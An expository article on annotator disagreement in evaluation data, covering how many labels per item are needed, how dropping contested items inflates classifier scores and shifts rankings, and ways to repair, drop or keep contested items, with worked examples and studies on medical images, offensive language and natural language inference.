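At least a quarter of the cases in the data set had an annotation certainty well below 1. Scoring against the single reference labels typically overestimated the classifiers' performance. Even with trust in the dermatologists fixed at a medium level, the share of cases in which a classifier's top three guesses included the reference condition varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable samples. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk made the labels more certain on average, but many cases remained very uncertain.

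The adjusted accuracy mostly captures annotation uncertainty. If a thousand dermatologists split 60-40 between two conditions, it is almost certain which condition ranks first, so a classifier loses nothing by ignoring the second. Stutz and colleagues therefore also checked whether a classifier's two or three best guesses were exactly the top two or three conditions in each sample. Scores on this test were much lower, and the ranking of the four classifiers changed, so a developer who chose by ordinary accuracy could have picked a different one.

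### How many labels describe the disagreement

To find out how many labels are enough, researchers need items that many people have already labelled. ChaosNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 annotators for whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, drew random samples of 3 to 100 labels per item and trained a language model on the vote shares in each sample. Kohli then used 467 other items to measure how closely the model's predicted probabilities matched the vote shares of all 100 annotators, and whether the model was least sure about the items that divided annotators the most.

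The table shows how much of the possible improvement each number of labels per item achieved. A model trained only on majority labels is at 0%, and one trained on all 100 labels per item is at 100%.

| Labels per item | Matching the vote shares | Identifying which items divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About 10 labels were enough to match the distribution, while identifying the contested items took 20 to 50. According to Kohli, this is because matching the distribution depends mainly on the share of the most common label, which a few annotators estimate well, while identifying contested items also depends on the shares of the rarer labels. A repeat on 990 chatbot conversations from DICES showed a similar pattern, where three labels gave 90% of the improvement on the first test and 62% on the second.

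These figures probably make small samples look better than they are, because a model that learns from 2,179 items can average out the sampling noise in each one. A team that wants to find the contested items in a test set can't average across items this way and has only each item's labels. Kohli also measured the correlation between the amount of disagreement in a small sample and the amount among all 100 annotators. It was 0.44 with three labels, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with 20, so even with 20 labels, the ranking of items by disagreement is somewhat wrong.

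*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) also arrives at about 20 annotators, but for measuring polarisation, meaning how far an item's annotators fall into opposing camps. Its estimates improved only slightly with more annotators, and some variation remained however many there were.

A team needs more labels per item if it cares about the views of a small group. If one annotator in ten belongs to the group, three randomly chosen annotators will include none of its members 73% of the time, and 15 will include none 21% of the time. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduces a method for estimating each group's opinions while filtering out careless labels. In simulations with 3 to 15 annotators per item, the method needed more labels as the group got smaller. Deliberately recruiting members of the group would be cheaper than adding random annotators until enough members are included.

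### More items or more labels per item

A team with a budget for 3,000 labels can label 1,000 items three times or 3,000 items once. The better choice depends on what the test is for.

If the test only has to show which of two classifiers is better at a yes/no task, one label per item is usually best. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves this for large enough budgets, and a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and accuracies found no exception. Suppose each label is right 80% of the time. When the classifiers disagree, the label matches the correct one 80% of the time, so the better classifier's measured lead is on average only 60% of its true lead. A majority of three labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the measured lead to 79% of the true one, a 1.32-fold increase. Using those labels on three times as many items instead reduces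 the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Majority voting with three labels can never increase the measured lead by more than a factor of 1.5, so labelling more items is better.

Dorner and Hardt's result assumes that the majority view of all possible annotators is the right answer, that fresh items cost almost nothing, and that label errors don't favour the worse classifier. The last assumption could fail if the worse classifier had trained on part of the test set. The result also doesn't apply to a team that wants to know a classifier's actual accuracy, because wrong labels distort that score.

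*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the same advice for machine translation, where the ratings are more complicated. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators rated every translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by choosing subsets of the ratings. They called a ranking stable if a repeat study kept the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly. One rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents, in both language pairs. Differences between documents evidently added more noise than differences between translators. The researchers note that their raters were trained experts and that they looked only at rankings. They also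 did not test more than two ratings per document, so the results are little help in judging whether ten would be better.

The advice changes when the reference is the range of human opinion. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated ratings based on real data sets, including social media comments each rated for toxicity by five people. They compared an ideal model with a slightly worse one to find how many ratings a test needed to detect a significant difference (one that would occur less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good). For many common scores, 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few. When the score was the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human mean rating, 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings each. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could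 make the test more sensitive.

One of their scores benefited more from extra items than from extra ratings per item. It counted only how often one model came closer to the human mean than the other. If the two models are 0.10 and 0.12 away from the mean, and new ratings move the first to 0.11, it is still closer, so extra ratings rarely change the result, although they change the average distance every time. A majority label likewise changes only if new votes overturn it. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, therefore recommend more items for comparing models with the majority vote and more annotators for capturing the range of opinions.

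For every data set tested in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), 1,000 labels or fewer in total were enough for at least one score, and the design that needed the fewest labels almost always had more than ten per item. But the study treated labels on different items as independent. In practice the same person labels many items, so a harsh annotator pushes the labels on all of them in the same direction.

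Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for each annotator rating many items by sampling annotators together with all their labels. For the toxicity comments, which the same people had rated in batches of 20, this raised the budget needed to find a significant difference in accuracy from 500 labels to 2,500. For the 350 DICES conversations, the average-distance score still needed 1,000 labels, but the best number of labels per item rose from 40 to 100.

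These simulation results don't fully match Dorner and Hardt's findings. For accuracy against the most common label, the cheapest design had one label per item for the toxicity comments but 40 for DICES. This may be partly because the simulated models also answer each item as many times as it has human labels, so more labels per item make the models' scores steadier too. The number of annotators also matters, since the DICES results looked much like those for the toxicity comments when the researchers cut the dataset to five annotators.

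Dorner and Hardt suggest that teams first collect several labels on a small sample, use the disagreements to improve the guideline, and then label each item in the full test set once. This works for ranking classifiers, but with one label per item the team can't see which items are contested, so it can't exclude them, label them "cannot tell" or compute useful soft labels. For those purposes it needs many labels on at least some randomly chosen items. Collecting more labels only where the first three annotators split would be cheaper, but it would miss contested items on which those three happened to agree. In the first version of the invented set, it would miss nine of the 17 disputed answers.

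## What dropping contested items does to a score

Excluding contested items before scoring is the easiest of the three treatments to carry out. It usually raises the classifier's score, even though the classifier has not changed.

### Where the extra points come from

Accuracy on a whole test set is a weighted average of the accuracy on its clear items and the accuracy on its contested ones:

*overall accuracy = share of clear items × accuracy on them + share of contested items × accuracy on them*

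In the invented set, 80 of the 100 chatbot answers are unanimous, and the classifier matches the majority label on 76 of them, or 95%. It matches 12 of the 20 contested answers, or 60%. So

*overall accuracy = 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 76% + 12% = 88%*

A classifier that gets 95% of 80 clear items and 60% of 20 contested items right scores 88% on the full set. Dropping the contested items raises its score to 95%. The seven-point gain equals the share of contested items (0.2) times the gap between the two accuracies (35 points). The score stays the same if a classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of item, and falls if it is more accurate on the contested ones.

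Scores from different test sets are hard to compare because they depend on the share of contested items in each set. A classifier that is right on 95% of uncontested items and 60% of contested ones would score 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81% on a test set where 40% of the items are contested. The same classifier would score 88% if 20% were contested, and 95% if all contested items were dropped.

Exclusion can also change which classifier scores higher. Suppose a second classifier matches the majority label on 72 of the 80 clear answers and 18 of the 20 contested ones. It scores higher than the first classifier on the full set (90% to 88%) but lower on the clear answers alone (90% to 95%). The better choice depends on whether the majority labels for the 20 contested answers are meaningful.

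### The argument for testing only on clear items

In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) argued that developers should test classifiers only on items that annotators agree on. They reasoned that a contested item has no correct label, so scoring against an arbitrary one adds noise, which hides real differences between classifiers.

The two researchers divide items into easy and hard ones. Annotators all choose the same label for an easy item, but on a hard one each of them in effect chooses at random. The researchers had seen something like this in their own work on metaphor, where annotators who returned to a text after four to eight weeks took back some of their labels. They argue that the definitions annotators currently work from cannot determine the correct label of a hard item, and so do not allow a fair comparison. They still want researchers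 to study hard items, because these show where the definitions need work. An item can go back into the test set once a better definition settles its label.

The objection to dropping contested items is that many of them have a correct label, because they concern a hidden fact. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman distinguish their case from medicine, where even the hardest diagnosis presumably has a true answer. For questions of judgment, a test could use the split among annotators as the reference.

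The majority labels of contested items are not always arbitrary, either. For *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues collected 10,753 tweets, each labelled offensive or not by five crowd workers. They trained a language model on 900 tweets with 3-2 votes, then trained it again after replacing the majority labels with random ones. Its F1, a score explained below, fell from 0.639 to 0.505. If the majority labels had also been random, replacing them would have made no difference.

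The second step, about noise, follows if the labels on hard items are coin tosses. Suppose two classifiers are equally good and answer hard items independently of each other. On each hard item, there is a 1/4 chance that only the first matches the label, a 1/4 chance that only the second does, and a 1/2 chance that both or neither do. With *R* hard items, the difference between their numbers of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(*R*/2). If a test set of 900 items contains 125 hard ones, the standard deviation is about 8, so a lead of 16 items, or 1.8 points, could easily be luck. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman use a more cautious bound, under which a lead must exceed 35 items to rule out chance.

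This calculation probably overstates the noise in most comparisons. An arbitrary label favors one classifier over the other only when the two give different answers, and two versions of the same model often give the same answer. The noise also matters less in larger test sets, because quadrupling the number of items halves the random variation in percentage scores.

Excluding contested items does not remove all of the noise, because annotators who guess on hard items sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 yes/no items. If they guess at random on hard items and disagree only on those, they should agree on about half of them, so the 900 agreements probably include about 100 hard items. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that there could be up to 125 (at 95% confidence), almost 14% of the items kept. Kappa in this example is 0.8, which most researchers would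 accept. Being 95% sure that at most 5% of the kept items are hard would require the annotators to disagree on no more than 33 items, a kappa of about 0.93.

Adding annotators would help, because hard items would then be less likely to get a unanimous vote. With five annotators, 660 unanimous items out of 1,000 would meet the same 5% target, even though kappa might be only 0.64. Under this model, kappa is a poor guide to whether the unanimous items are clean.

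The same formula gives up to 12 hard answers among the 80 unanimous ones in the invented set, which has three annotators and 20 contested answers. If the team keeps all 100 answers, up to 32 are hard, and two equally good classifiers could easily differ by eight points through luck. They could still differ by about six if the team drops the contested answers.

The final step in the argument is that this noise hides real differences. If one classifier gets 95% of clear items right and another gets 85%, and both get 50% of the hard items, they score 86% and 78% on the invented set. The hard items shrink a 10-point lead to eight and add random variation. This assumes that the classifiers are equally accurate on the hard items. The second classifier in the earlier example matched 18 of the 20 contested labels, and guessing would match at least that many only about once in 5,000 tries. Dropping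 those answers would hide a real difference, although the difference might only be that this classifier had learned the annotators' habits. The first classifier's 12 out of 20 is not evidence that it did better than guessing, since guessing would do at least as well a quarter of the time.

### Experts as coin tosses

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, asked what score a competent expert should get when the reference is a majority label. They assume that an expert with the same training as the reference panel will choose the majority label as often as the panel did. If three of five doctors see a finding on an X-ray, another doctor will see it with probability 3/5. Scoring an expert is then like tossing a weighted coin for each item, and

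*expected accuracy = average share of the panel that backed the majority label*

An expert tested on 100 items where 60% of the panel backed each label has a 98% chance of scoring at least 50%, but only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of reaching 80%. If 90% of the panel had backed each label, the chance of reaching 80% would be 99%. Someone guessing on yes/no questions would score about 50% on either set, so the expert would lead the guesser by 40 points on the second set but only 10 on the first. In the invented set, a fourth annotator should match the majority on 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 67% = 93% of answers.

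Medical studies often report F1 instead of accuracy because most patients don't have the condition. F1 combines precision (the share of the reader's positive calls that match the reference label) with recall (the share of the positive cases that the reader found). If *p* is the share backing the majority label and *m* is the share of items whose majority label is positive, the coin-toss model gives

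*expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)*

For *p* = 0.9, expected F1 is 0.90 when 50% of the items are positive, 0.64 when 10% are, and 0.15 when 1% are. So a low F1 can mean that the experts disagree, that the condition is rare, or both. Unlike accuracy, F1 on a whole test set is not simply the weighted average of the scores on its parts.

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public data set. Five radiologists had marked each X-ray for nine conditions, and their majority vote was the reference. Three other radiologists and four AI models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.1) read the same X-rays. The researchers scored these readers separately on X-rays where the panel had voted 3-2, 4-1 and 5-0.

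The three radiologists had an average F1 of 0.89 where the panel was unanimous and 0.55 where it split 3-2. The 0.89 excludes four conditions that the panel rarely found, and including them lowers it to 0.71. Accuracy is easier to compare because it does not depend on how common a condition is. It was 95% on unanimous X-rays and 63% on 3-2 splits, close to the 60% that the coin-toss model predicts for such splits.

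This table shows accuracy for three of the conditions. "Support devices" are objects such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Condition | Panel vote | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3-2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| | 4-1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| | 5-0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| Lung opacity | 3-2 | 106 | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| | 4-1 | 125 | 83% | 82% | 79% |
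| | 5-0 | 269 | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Enlarged heart | 3-2 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| | 4-1 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 71% |
| | 5-0 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 90% |

The gap between radiologists and models mostly shrinks as the panel agrees less. For support devices, Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by 26 points on unanimous X-rays but by only five on 3-2 splits. Its accuracy on the unanimous X-rays was no better than its overall 72%, so excluding contested X-rays would have raised the radiologists' score and left the model's unchanged.

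The effect is weaker for the other two conditions. Gemini 3's gap grew from three points to seven for both, while GPT-5.1's gap for an enlarged heart shrank from 10 points on 3-2 splits to eight on unanimous X-rays. Elangovan and colleagues emphasise a bigger difference in F1 for an enlarged heart, where Gemini 3 was 0.02 behind the radiologists overall and 0.35 behind on unanimous X-rays. But only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so the 0.35 gap is based on very few positive cases.

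Researchers have concluded that a model can appear to match experts just because a test has many contested items. Earlier studies reported expert-level results on CheXpert, with an F1 of 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists. When neither score is high, similar scores are weak evidence that the model reads X-rays as well as a radiologist.

Contested items also made models harder to compare. On X-rays with 3-2 splits, Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3, while on unanimous X-rays Gemini 3 was clearly ahead. This fits the claim that noise hides real differences, but other results in the same paper show that the effect depends on the number of items. Elangovan and colleagues also tested four language models on three collections of sentence pairs, asking whether one sentence follows from the other. In one collection, accuracy ranged from 50% to 61% on 1,599 pairs with 3-2 votes and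 from 69% to 89% on 5,759 unanimous pairs. The differences between models were smaller on the contested pairs, but the order was the same, as it was in the other two collections apart from one tie. Each collection had well over a thousand contested items, so the noise was too small to reverse the ranking.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, show what happens when contested items take up too much of a test. They used an algorithm that deletes the items that are easy for a chosen model, and applied it with 18 different models in turn. A disproportionate number of the remaining items had low annotator agreement. On one set of sentence pairs, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Most of the scores then lay between 35% and 45%,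 so a few answers could move a model several places in the ranking, and the ranking changed with the choice of filtering model. The researchers warn that such comparisons depend on the examples with the most disputed labels. Low agreement explains only part of these results, because the filter also selected items that models get wrong for other reasons.

### Are experts interchangeable?

The coin-toss model treats every expert as a random draw from the same pool. CheXpert can test this assumption because its three additional radiologists were not on the reference panel. For mammograms and sentence pairs, the researchers had no annotators outside the panel, so they simulated another human by drawing from the reference labels. Those simulated scores agree with the model by construction.

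On average, the CheXpert radiologists performed much as the model predicts, but the fit was worse for individual conditions. On X-rays with a 4-1 vote, the model predicts 80% accuracy, while the radiologists reached 90% for support devices and 73% for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Perhaps a support device such as a pacemaker is easy to see once a reader looks for it, and the one dissenter on the panel had missed it. If so, a dissent is weak evidence of what the next radiologist will do.

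The average can also hide differences between individuals. Suppose that annotator C cast the dissenting vote on all 20 contested answers in the invented set because C reads the guideline more strictly. The model predicts that a fourth annotator will match the majority on 93% of answers. But an annotator who reads the guideline as A and B do would match the majority on every answer, and one who reads it as C does would match on 80%. If two-thirds of annotators are like A and B, 93% is the right average, but no individual annotator would be expected to score 93%.

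Elangovan and colleagues also go too far when they say that the expected accuracy of any classifier follows the same rule. Suppose 60% of all experts would answer yes to a question. A classifier that always answers yes will match the majority label of a five-expert panel 68% of the time, but a single new expert will match it only 54% of the time. The classifier does better because it always gives the most common opinion, which an individual expert doesn't. So a model that beats radiologists on contested X-rays may have been lucky or may have learned the typical opinion, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

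The assumption that annotators are interchangeable matters most when a question has a correct answer that they can't observe directly. If a specialist in heart disease disagrees with four general radiologists, the model gives all five votes equal weight, even though a better test, such as an ultrasound of the heart, might prove the specialist right. The paper limits its model to subjective questions with majority labels and says that objective questions should count as fully certain. But X-ray findings are not clearly subjective. An enlarged heart is a physical fact that radiologists estimate from an image, so the majority label may be wrong. A score of 63% on 3-2 splits therefore doesn't show that radiologists are right only 63% of the time.

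### Reporting by agreement level

Elangovan and colleagues ask researchers to report a separate score for each level of agreement whenever experts don't score highly, along with the number of items, the number of labels per item and the share of positive items at each level. They do not recommend deleting contested items. They suggest that an overall score below 80% on a yes/no task is not a reliable basis for conclusions by itself. This threshold is a rule of thumb, since the paper's calculations depend on the number of items and how many are positive.

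For the invented set, with three labels per answer, the report would look like this:

| Vote | Answers | Majority label is harmful | Classifier's accuracy | Expected for a fourth annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-0 | 80 | 25% | 95% | 100% |
| 2-1 | 20 | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| All | 100 | 30% | 88% | 93% |

Readers who favor excluding contested items can use the first row, and those who don't can use the last. Nobody could work out the 88% from the 95% in the first row alone. The table also shows that the classifier scores five points below a typical annotator on the clear answers, where the annotators' doubts can't explain its errors.

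The contested group is often small, which makes its accuracy estimate imprecise. With 12 correct answers out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Some items will also be in the wrong group, because three labels miss a lot of disagreement. The 3-0 row therefore contains some disputed answers, and the 100% for a fourth annotator is too high.

Scoring only the items that annotators agree on can reveal a gap that doesn't appear in the overall score. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a classifier that suggests three possible diagnoses from photos of a patient's skin. Overall, its suggestions included the reference diagnosis in 71% to 74% of cases, and it was about equally accurate on photos taken by clinicians and by patients. On cases where three dermatologists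 had agreed, its accuracy was 82% for clinicians' photos and 72% for patients'. Dermatologists were above 90% on both.

Leonardelli and colleagues had already used such a breakdown in 2021 to explain why programs for detecting offensive language appeared so good. Most entries in a 2020 competition called OffensEval had an F1 above 0.90, but the researchers' own classifier got about 0.75 on tweets they had balanced by agreement level. They asked five crowd workers to label 1,173 tweets from the competition's English test set again and then recalculated the scores of 81 entries:

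| Vote | Tweets | Average F1 of the 81 entries | F1 of the researchers' best classifier on their own tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 887 | 0.915 | 0.860 |
| 4-1 | 173 | 0.817 | 0.768 |
| 3-2 | 113 | 0.656 | 0.574 |

Three-quarters of the competition's tweets were unanimous, which probably explains much of why the scores were high. Leonardelli and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion to Beigman Klebanov and Beigman and asked for more contested items in test sets, arguing that developers will otherwise overestimate how well their programs handle the messages that people disagree about. The breakdown was rough, with only 113 tweets in the lowest group, and it does not separate tweets that are hard to understand from those on which people's values differ.

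Bazaid and Zubiaga found a similar pattern in 2026 with newer models and the Arabic comments described earlier. They compared GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, with two smaller models they had trained on the annotators' labels. All three were wrong on 30% to 45% of contested comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones, depending on the dialect. Their overall scores on the combined test set were close, with an F1 averaged over the two categories of 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.77 for the better of the two trained models.

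But the models made opposite mistakes. When only one of the three annotators had called a comment sexist, GPT-5.6 Terra still called it sexist 51% to 59% of the time. The trained models had their highest error rate on comments that two annotators had called sexist, and missed 31% to 56% of those. A platform that used GPT-5.6 Terra would delete comments that most people accept, and one that used a trained model would leave up comments that most people find sexist. A moderation tool has to decide about these contested comments, which make up a third of this data set.

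Excluding the contested comments would not have completely hidden the difference. Of the comments that no annotator had called sexist, GPT-5.6 Terra still flagged 18% to 23%, compared with 12% to 14% for the trained models. Exclusion would have hurt four language models designed for Arabic, which called so many harmless Egyptian comments sexist that they were about as accurate on contested comments as on unanimous ones, or more accurate.

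### What else a team removes

Contested items are rarely a random sample of a test set, so dropping them changes the makeup of the set. In the invented set, half of the contested answers and a quarter of the unanimous ones have a harmful majority. Dropping the contested answers lowers the share of harmful answers from 30% to 25%.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, checked for such changes when they built a test of moral judgment. Each question describes an event that ended badly and asks how responsible a character is, or how much blame they deserve, with the options "no", "low", "medium" and "high". Two experts in social psychology independently answered 8,800 questions and agreed on 86.8% of them. The researchers removed the 1,161 questions on which the experts differed, leaving 7,639, so that each question would have a single reference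 label and the experts would not be forced to agree on ambiguous cases.

The researchers then compared the questions before and after the removal. The mix of relationships between characters, such as a boss and an employee, shifted by at most 1.1 percentage points. The share of questions with a given feature, such as a character with a duty to prevent the harm, shifted by at most 2.4 points. But the removal took out 17% of the questions based on real stories from an online forum, which were meant to supply the ambiguity of everyday life, and only 11% of those based on scenarios the researchers wrote.

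The answers changed more than the topics did. These are the blame labels for the scenarios that the researchers had written:

| Blame | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 583 | 556 | 5% |
| Medium | 733 | 550 | 25% |
| Low | 744 | 639 | 14% |
| No | 612 | 592 | 3% |

The experts mostly agreed on who deserved a lot of blame or none, so removing contested questions took much more from the middle of the scale than from the ends. A language model that rarely answers "medium" will therefore look better on the filtered test than it would have on the full one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining questions represent cases on which experts agree and that their checks can't recover the disagreements they removed. They also compared only the questions, so whether the removal affected the ranking of the 32 language models they tested is unknown. With just two experts,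 some ambiguous questions must also have stayed in the test because the experts agreed by chance.

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) examines what a data set's rules left out and whether this changes a comparison between models. A filter can change scores a lot but rankings very little. *MMGist* (2026) cut a pool of 23,250 questions about images to 7,262, partly by removing questions that models could answer without really using the image. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order, and the top three models stayed the same. That filter did not use annotator disagreement, and it removed questions that were too easy, while excluding contested items tends to remove hard ones. But a team can test the effect of any filter on rankings in the same way, by scoring the same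 models on both versions.

Selecting items by agreement can also mislead researchers who study disagreement itself. The ChaosNLI dataset contains 100 new labels for each of a set of sentence pairs chosen because their original vote was 3-2. An analysis of this dataset found that pairs containing certain logical words differed in how much people disagreed. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) repeated the analysis on sentence pairs that had not been selected for low agreement, and the pattern did not appear. The paper therefore recommends that researchers who find a pattern in data selected by agreement state the selection rule as a condition of the finding.

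## Which contested items to repair, drop or keep

Annotators can disagree because one made a mistake, the guideline was vague, or their values differ, and dropping every contested item ignores these distinctions. A team can instead find out why annotators disagreed on each item, repair the items that a second look can fix, drop the unusable ones and keep the rest.

### Sorting by cause

Slips take the least work to fix. The team should ask all the annotators to label the item again without seeing the earlier votes, because two out of three people can slip as well as one, and because asking only the dissenter hints at the answer the team wants. Mixing in some unanimous items hides the purpose of the relabeling and shows how many slips the unanimous votes contain. If most slips come from one careless person, the team can discard that person's labels. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference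 Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a survey in which six of the 86 participants failed a control question meant to test attention, and the researchers excluded all their answers.

If the disagreement matrix shows that annotators confuse one pair of categories, the team rewrites the passage of the guideline that separates them. Annotators then relabel every item that the new wording could affect, including the unanimous ones. With only two labels, the matrix can't show which distinction is unclear, so the team has to read the contested items and look for a shared feature, such as quoted insults. Kraus and Kroll recommend doing this in a small pilot study before the main labelling starts.

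They also warn against writing ever stricter rules to raise agreement. In a case they retell, UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were, with a strong focus on high agreement, and put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A rewritten guideline should therefore give sensible labels for a few obvious cases.

Relabelling cannot fix items that are unreadable, duplicate another item or fall outside the task. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, asked six dermatologists to diagnose 270 magnified images of skin lesions, 18 of which were too blurred or poor to diagnose. The researchers also found duplicates in the data set. At one setting, their automatic blur filter caught 83% of the blurred images but also rejected 37% of the good ones, so a person still needs to check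 what a filter flags.

If an item is contested because it lacks information, such as the rest of a conversation, the team can add the missing part, if it exists, and ask for new labels. If it doesn't exist, whether to keep the item depends on what the classifier will face in use. A moderation tool has to judge tweets that make little sense alone, so its test set should include them. A clinic would retake a blurred photo, so a classifier used there doesn't need to be tested on one.

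Items that are still contested after the repairs and removals stay in the test set with their annotators' votes. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), which describes a competition for systems that predict disagreement, gives an example. Four annotators rated how close in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from -5 to 5, and they answered -3, -1, 4 and 5. None of these ratings is an obvious slip, since the answer depends on how much the difference between seeing a spaceship and seeing its crew matters to the reader.

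Suppose a team reviews the 20 contested answers in the invented set this way:

| What the review finds | Answers | What the team does | Classifier's matches before | Classifier's matches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | 4 | Relabels them, and the votes become unanimous | 2 | 3 |
| No rule about quoted insults | 6 | Adds a rule and relabels them, and the votes become unanimous | 4 | 5 |
| Duplicate or garbled text | 2 | Drops them | 1 | – |
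| Annotators still disagree | 8 | Keeps them with their votes | 5 | 5 |

Relabelling reverses the majority on one of the slips and on three of the answers with quoted insults, which changes some of the classifier's matches. The team also relabels the unanimous answers that contain quoted insults, and their labels stay the same. The classifier now matches 89 of 98 answers (91%), up from 88% before the review. It would have scored 95% if the team had dropped all 20 contested answers.

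### Asking annotators for their reasons

In the invented set, the causes of disagreement are known by assumption. With real votes, a team needs more evidence to identify them, and the most direct way to get it is to ask the annotators.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) turned this into a two-round procedure in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators first decided, for each of 500 sentence pairs, whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same annotators read all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without seeing who had written them, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone who chose it later rejected their own explanation.

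In one item, the text mentions that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and annotators had to judge the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two of the four chose "neither" because the text gives no upper limit. A third chose "contradiction" and explained that the text "says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". That annotator rejected this explanation in the second round, so the label counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation. The fourth chose "follows", and all four rejected the explanation for that label.

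Annotators rejected at least one of their own explanations on 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%). Often another explanation still supported the same label, so only 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Removing the rejected explanations raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and left an average of 1.5 labels per pair. The data contained both many mistakes and many pairs with more than one defensible label. The error rate may differ in ordinary data, because the researchers drew these pairs from a collection known for disagreement.

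The researchers also tried keeping only the explanations that at least two of the writer's three colleagues accepted. Alpha rose to 0.69, but removing labels that most colleagues reject raises agreement whether those labels are mistakes or minority views. However, people don't always recognise their own mistakes. Of 153 rejected explanations for "neither", 92 were rejected only by colleagues and still accepted by the person who wrote them.

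A lone vote for a label was only weak evidence that the label was an error. When the researchers ranked the 878 labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors, compared with about 15 expected in a random 100. For the other 58, at least one annotator who had chosen the label still defended it on reflection. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowd workers found 35 errors in the top 100, and ranking by the colleagues' second-round judgments found 47. GPT-4, a 2023 language model that could read the explanations, found 46.

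The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or five minutes per pair. Zuo, Plank and Peng, in *EVADE*, object to the time this takes and to the risk that a few people will miss plausible labels, and propose using language models to generate and check the explanations. A faster option is to ask for explanations only on contested items. At the same speed, the 20 contested answers in the invented set would take each annotator under two hours. But this would miss errors that all the annotators agreed on.

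### Confidence ratings and case details

Asking annotators how sure they are takes only a few seconds per item. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), each of 150 pairs of transcripts of AI agents serving customers went to three annotators. They chose the better transcript on one criterion, such as friendliness, and marked their choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. The vote was 2-1 on 49% of the pairs. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three annotators were certain and 0.270 on the other 109.

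Annotators' confidence can help explain why they disagree. If the dissenter was unsure, a second look or more information may settle the item. If everyone was certain, another look will probably change little, and the team should check whether the annotators understand the criterion differently or value different things. When two people judged the same pair of transcripts and were both certain, they chose the same one 78% of the time (137 of 176 comparisons), compared with 61% when at least one was not certain. Random guessing would give 50%. Dropping all low-confidence items would remove many on which people agree and keep many on which they don't.

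A team might also hope to predict contested items from their content, without going back to the annotators. HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer health questions, has plenty of data for trying this. Physicians judged whether a model's response to a conversation met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments on 29,511 cases and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

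The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in the judgments, and the physician's general strictness for only 2.4%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably from each other, and accounting for HealthBench's topic labels did not reduce the unexplained variation. A model that read the full text of each case was no better than chance at predicting disagreement, and one that used simple features such as response length was only slightly better.

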